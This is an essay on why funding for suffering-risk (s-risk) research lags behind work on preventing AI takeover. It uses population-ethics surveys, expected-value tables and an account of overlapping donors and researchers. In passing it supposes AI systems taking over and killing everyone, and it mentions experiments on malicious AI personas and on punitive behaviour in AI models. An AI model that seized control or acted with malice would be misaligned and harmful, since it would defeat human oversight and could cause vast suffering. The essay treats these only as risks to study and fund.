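Most people seem to count suffering more heavily than happiness, though how much more depends on the question. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. In one version, some of them constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants judged that this world should exist only if at least about 75 per cent of its people were happy.

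Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. A second experiment, with 356 people, therefore used a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss. When the unhappy people were at −100 and the happy people at +100, participants still wanted 72 per cent to be happy, or about 2.6 happy people for each unhappy one.

Other answers from the same experiment make it risky to treat these figures as an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the others suffered extremely, participants wanted 82 per cent of people to be happy. If mild means 1 and extreme means 100, someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would need 99 per cent. When the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, 1 per cent would be enough on the same scale, but participants wanted 62 per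 cent. They seem to have looked for a comfortable majority of happy people instead of multiplying numbers by intensity. Stijn Bruers, a reviewer in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, also expects answers to a related question, whether adding a happy person to the world is good, to depend strongly on the other options people have.

Questions about causing or accepting pain produce more extreme answers. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which all 14 participants refused to give one person a minute of intense pain so that ten others could have a minute of intense pleasure, and 13 said they would refuse however many people benefited. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45 per cent would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. It also cites a 2017 survey of 14,866 people by the Future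 of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. About a third of respondents ranked "minimizing suffering" first among aims for a future civilisation, making it the most popular choice. The question was about what a civilisation should strive for, so respondents may have taken its survival for granted.

The values of effective altruists matter more for AI safety funding, but the evidence about them is worse. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus proposed asking them how many people would have to live in a utopia to make up for 100 people in extreme suffering. Each person's answers would give a rough exchange rate, which he called the N-ratio. He wanted to see whether people who gave high answers to some questions also gave high answers to others, because a single exchange rate would mean little if they didn't.

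In September 2018 the Center on Long-Term Risk's grant fund paid the research group Rethink Priorities $26,000 to survey effective altruists about such questions and the public about wild-animal suffering. The fund's managers thought nobody else was likely to pay for the surveys, and they hoped the results would make compromise easier and lead some people to change their priorities. The results for effective altruists do not appear to be public.

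Existing surveys barely cover the subject. In a report on the annual EA Survey, Moss and Schmiess found preventing s-risks among the causes that respondents wrote in. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents would on average give 35 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to helping animals in the near term. Many of them clearly care about suffering, but the figures don't show how they would divide the longtermist money. In an online question session (*AMA*) with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a participant mentioned a poll in an effective altruism Facebook group in which the most popular answer was that no amount of happiness could outweigh a day of drowning in lava. The participant found that answer extremely strange. Facebook polls attract people who feel strongly, so this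 one is poor evidence of what most members think.

Even a good survey of effective altruists would reveal little about the few people who provide most of the money. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it also valued preventing suffering but was ambivalent about the Effective Altruism Foundation's focus on it, which supports the values explanation. But Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were due to support the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026, so a donor does not need suffering-focused values to give something. Values are a better explanation for the small size of these donors' gifts than for their decision to give.

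### A worked comparison of two grants

A donor's choice depends on both values and beliefs about what money can achieve. Suppose a sum of money could cut either the risk of extinction by one in a million or the risk of a future full of suffering by one in ten million. The s-risk grant is better only if the donor considers a future full of suffering more than ten times as bad as the loss of a good future.

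W depends on the exchange rate. If the bad future would replace a good one of the same size and intensity, the donor loses the good future and gets the bad one. Someone who counts both equally would set W at 2, and someone who counts suffering three times as heavily, as in the first survey, would set it at 4. At an exchange rate of 99 to 1, W is 100.

The table gives the value of the s-risk grant when the extinction grant is worth 1. Numbers above 1 favour the s-risk grant.

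| The s-risk grant cuts the risk by | W needed to break even | W = 2 | W = 4 | W = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

The values in the table all rise if the extinction grant achieves less. A donor who thinks takeover work already has plenty of money might expect the same sum to cut extinction risk by only one in ten million. Every value is then ten times higher, and in the second row even a donor with equal weights should choose the s-risk grant.

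The size of the bad future matters just as much. If only 1 per cent of people suffered and everyone else lived well, the loss by the donor's values would be 1 per cent as large as if everyone suffered. W would then reach 10 only at an exchange rate of about a thousand to one. To prioritise s-risks in an otherwise good future, most people who worry about them therefore need either a very high exchange rate or a belief that money spent on them would achieve much more.

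### Whether s-risks are less likely

The two reductions in the example could differ because the donor thinks extinction is more likely than an s-risk. Suppose a donor puts the chance of extinction through AI at 10 per cent and the chance of an s-risk at 1 per cent. A grant that could remove 1/100,000 of either risk would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million and the chance of an s-risk by one in ten million.

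But a grant may remove a larger fraction of a risk that few people work on. If the same money could remove one ten-thousandth of the s-risk, it would also lower the probability of that risk by one in a million, and any donor with W above 1 should choose the s-risk grant. Takeover work receives at least 80 times as much money as s-risk work, so a tenfold difference is possible if s-risk groups have useful projects they have not yet been able to fund.

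No major donor appears to have published an estimate of how likely s-risks are, which makes this explanation hard to test. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which wanted more money for the subject, called threats a possible major source of suffering but gave no probability. In a public exchange about why people disagree over s-risks, one participant thought the disagreement came mostly from moral views, and another answered that factual beliefs also played a significant role, but neither had data.

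Grant records can't distinguish donors with a low W from donors who expect only a small cut in risk. A donor with W at 100 who expects a cut of one in a billion values the s-risk grant at 0.1, and a donor with W at 2 who expects a cut of one in ten million values it at 0.2. Both give their money to prevent extinction instead, even though they disagree widely about W and about how much the s-risk grant would achieve.

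### Projects that are hard to find

A donor may accept that s-risks are terrible and reasonably likely but not know what to fund. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), members discussed whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive. One contributor noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

The s-risk field had the same difficulty. From July 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund gave Samuel Martin about $111,000 in several grants, mainly to connect research on interacting AI systems to specific catastrophes. Its managers wrote that significant uncertainty remained about which failures this research was meant to prevent and what would count as success. The fund also gave Jaime Sevilla about $12,000 for a model of when actions are urgent, partly to refine an argument for preventing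 extinction. The managers thought such basic research was probably very hard to turn into significant new insights.

Outsiders had similar doubts. At the end of 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a testimonial for the center that he was glad someone was working on fates worse than the destruction of civilisation, but that he would support the center more strongly if it spent less effort on what seemed to him obvious dead ends. The center had not shared most of that year's research with its intended readers, so few donors could judge for themselves.

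Projects may also do harm, a risk the center's own researchers raise about bargaining methods. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of cutting s-risk by one in ten million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then one in 50 million. To beat the same extinction grant, the project would need W to be above 50 instead of 10. Takeover work can also backfire, for example by speeding up AI development, so a careful donor would make a similar deduction for both kinds of work.

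The funding record supports this explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the center's fund have made few grants in years when they had money to spare. The simplest reason is that they found too few projects they trusted, although slow or overworked staff could have had the same effect.

DiGiovanni, however, suggests that significantly reducing s-risks might be easier than making progress on other long-term priorities. The center's experiments on malicious AI personas are the best evidence for this view, since they quickly produced testable results and a countermeasure that takes little effort. But donors who worry about takeover would be more willing to fund these experiments than the rest of the center's work, so the experiments' success does little to increase the share of money with a stated aim of reducing suffering.

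### Does preventing takeover already reduce s-risks?

If money for alignment research also prevents most s-risks, a donor has little need for a separate s-risk budget. The older debate was about extinction in general. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. One method they consider is to add up the welfare of all sentient beings now on Earth and project it forward. They conclude that efforts to prevent extinction do more good than harm on average.

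DiGiovanni replied that this conclusion is not robust. He disputes their ethical premises and their predictions about future civilisations, and thinks reducing s-risks or steering the future in a better direction is more promising. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also list reasons why preventing extinction could be harmful on average.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one. For example, a grant might raise the chance of survival by ten in a million, with eight of the ten leading to a good future and two to an equally large but miserable one. A donor who counts suffering three times as heavily as happiness gets 8 − 3 × 2 = 2 and should make the grant. A donor who counts it five times as heavily gets 8 − 5 × 2 = −2 and should expect the grant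 to do more harm than good.

Althaus expresses the same idea with a second number, the E-ratio, which is the ratio of good to bad that a person expects in the future. In this example it is 4. Preventing extinction looks good to people whose E-ratio is higher than their N-ratio and bad to people whose E-ratio is lower. Two donors with the same values can therefore disagree about it if one is more optimistic about the future.

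AI takeover is hard to classify in this debate because AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation. In the 2025 debate, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished human extinction from the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. By his definition, most alignment work counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. A participant in the week's *Discussion thread* agreed that reducing AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures in which some intelligence survives, even if all humans die.

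Comparing how much suffering would occur under AI takeover and under human control helps the case for alignment as a way to reduce s-risks. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of AI takeover, and that an s-risk follows 3 per cent of takeovers and 1 per cent of futures under human control. The total chance of an s-risk is then 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 per cent. Preventing takeover entirely would lower it to 1 per cent, a reduction of one sixth. The remaining risk would come from futures in which people kept control.

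Preventing takeover could also increase the risk. If only 0.5 per cent of takeovers led to an s-risk, for instance because most of the new rulers felt nothing and built nothing that could suffer, preventing takeover would raise the total from 0.95 to 1 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows why people who mainly want to prevent suffering disagree about alignment.

Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote two of the early works on s-risks, distinguishes views that focus on preventing the worst outcomes from those that focus on achieving the best ones. He argues that people with the first kind of view generally have no reason to want extinction risk reduced, because survival makes it possible to spread suffering through space. But he thinks they should probably support alignment, because it could prevent a superintelligent AI system from creating vast amounts of suffering. He considers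 this very uncertain.

DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. For example, an obedient AI system can serve a cruel owner, and a disobedient one might never cause suffering.

Several people in the 2025 debate reasoned roughly as this explanation predicts. One contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week* listed activities that mainly improve the future but thought activities that also help humanity survive were more effective. Another argued that the debate matters little because few projects clearly serve only one of these aims. The participants were a self-selected group on one forum, and the large funders may reason differently.

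Open Philanthropy's behaviour only partly fits the explanation that s-risk work overlaps with alignment work. In 2019 it encouraged s-risk researchers to emphasise aims that other longtermists share, which makes sense for a funder that saw a large overlap. But a funder that cared about the remaining dangers would also fund work on them, and the 21 research areas in its 2025 request for proposals did not include conflict between AI systems. The overlap can explain why s-risk work receives less money than takeover work, but not why work on the dangers that alignment does not cover receives so little.

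If Gloor is right, some people who mainly want to prevent suffering will also give to alignment research. Their money then counts as ordinary AI safety funding, so the share underestimates how much people care about s-risks.

### Fear for reputation

A funder could value the research and still avoid it because it might attract readers who conclude that humanity should end. This explanation has better direct evidence than most of the others, since Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that the foundation's work could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. The foundation's guidelines were meant to address that risk.

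The worry persisted in 2025, when a contributor to the debate week objected to holding it at all, because publicly discussing trade-offs between extinction and other dangers could alienate people and make it harder to find allies. The debate included conventional longtermist subjects, such as how to reach the best futures, so a debate about futures full of suffering would presumably worry this person more.

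Concern for reputation can affect grants on other subjects too. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Good Ventures is Moskovitz's foundation and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Muehlhauser did not say why, but a critic in the same discussion thought that Good Ventures had strong opinions on matters that affect its reputation. This shows only that a large funder can leave out a subject for reasons other than the quality of the projects.

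If fear of careless writing had been the main obstacle, more careful writing after 2019 should have brought in more money, as the foundation expected. The Center on Long-Term Risk followed the guidelines until at least the end of 2022, but there is no public sign of a second grant from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did recommend more for the center in 2026 than in 2025, including money from Moskovitz, who should have stayed away if the strongest version of this explanation were true. But he gave through a process in which other people evaluate the applicants, which may have made him more comfortable with the grant.

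Caution may have reduced funding more by limiting who heard about the subject, which led to fewer applicants and eventually fewer projects to fund. At the end of 2022 the center said that its careful approach to communication limited its outreach. It expected its community to keep growing only slowly without broader outreach to effective altruists.

### The same few people

The field grew out of a Swiss student group and is still small. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors, and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of its community. About 30 people attended its retreat on s-risks that year. An organisation with so few candidates cannot grow quickly, whatever its budget.

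The same people also appear on both sides of many grants.

| Person | Role in giving or receiving money | Role in the research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founded Macroscopic Ventures | Chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk's board until 2023, trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation until 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures | Directed the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, now a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation |
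| David Althaus | Vice president of Macroscopic's predecessor | Co-wrote an early essay on s-risks for the Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Jonas Vollmer | Board member of Macroscopic's predecessor, former manager of the center's fund | Directed the Effective Altruism Foundation with Stefan Torges, served on the center's board |
| Tobias Baumann | Manager of the center's fund | Trustee of the center, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering |
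| Caspar Oesterheld | Received $100,000 from the center's fund for his doctorate | Moved to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that Macroscopic Ventures funds |

Clifton used to direct the center, now makes grants for its most important donor, and is listed as a trustee by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which the same donor supports. Such overlap began early, when Donnelly, Vollmer, Baumann, Gloor and Oesterheld all commented on Althaus's proposal for a survey of exchange rates, written while he worked for the center's predecessor.

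Such overlap is normal in a new field, where the people who understand a subject best are often the only ones available to judge it. It can also make decisions better informed. When the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund supported Oesterheld in 2021, its managers already expected him to move to Carnegie Mellon, where the new laboratory would share his research interests. But outside donors get few independent opinions of the work, and researchers who disagree with the group have almost nowhere else to apply for funding.

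The fund also made repeat grants to the same people. Timothy Chan received $6,393 to work in Beijing for four months in 2021, $85,144 for a computer science degree in 2022 and £9,000 in 2024 for a joint project on testing AI models for punitive behaviour. This is a sensible way to train a researcher, but it builds a field slowly, and trained people can leave, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he went to OpenAI.

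The strongest evidence for this explanation is how little the groups ask for compared with what the sympathetic donor has. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 in its appeal for 2026, just over 1 per cent of what Macroscopic Ventures gave in 2025. If a lack of sympathetic donors had been holding the center back, Macroscopic could have provided the money alone. Macroscopic may not have wanted the center to depend on it too heavily, or it may have thought that extra money would achieve little without more researchers.

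The center's accounts point the same way. A shortage of money limited its hiring in 2023, after FTX collapsed, but probably not in 2024.

But a shortage of people can result from a shortage of money in earlier years. Researchers prefer fields with secure jobs, and large funders of AI safety know this. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. Nobody spent comparable amounts on training people to work on s-risks, and the center took only four summer fellows in 2025 despite record applications. A funder with Open Philanthropy's budget could have built a much larger field over ten years, so the small number of projects today does not explain why it chose not to.

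### Guessing a funder's reasons

Muehlhauser wrote that a rejection by Open Philanthropy "says nothing about why we declined to fund them", and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said the funder very often thinks the work is good but considers itself the wrong organisation to support it, or has other priorities that quarter. He added that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises.

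His critic in that discussion replied that Good Ventures provided about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, so projects Good Ventures would not support usually went unfunded. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own team. If the critic was roughly right, an applicant's chances depended heavily on one foundation's preferences, which outsiders could not easily learn.

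The warning applies even more to the Center on Long-Term Risk, because it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy rejected it. The center hoped to seek a grant from a large institution in the first half of 2023, but its public reports do not name the institution. Open Philanthropy could have rejected the center because of different values, doubts about the research, concern for reputation or a full budget. If the center never applied to Open Philanthropy again, none of these reasons explains why it received no grant.
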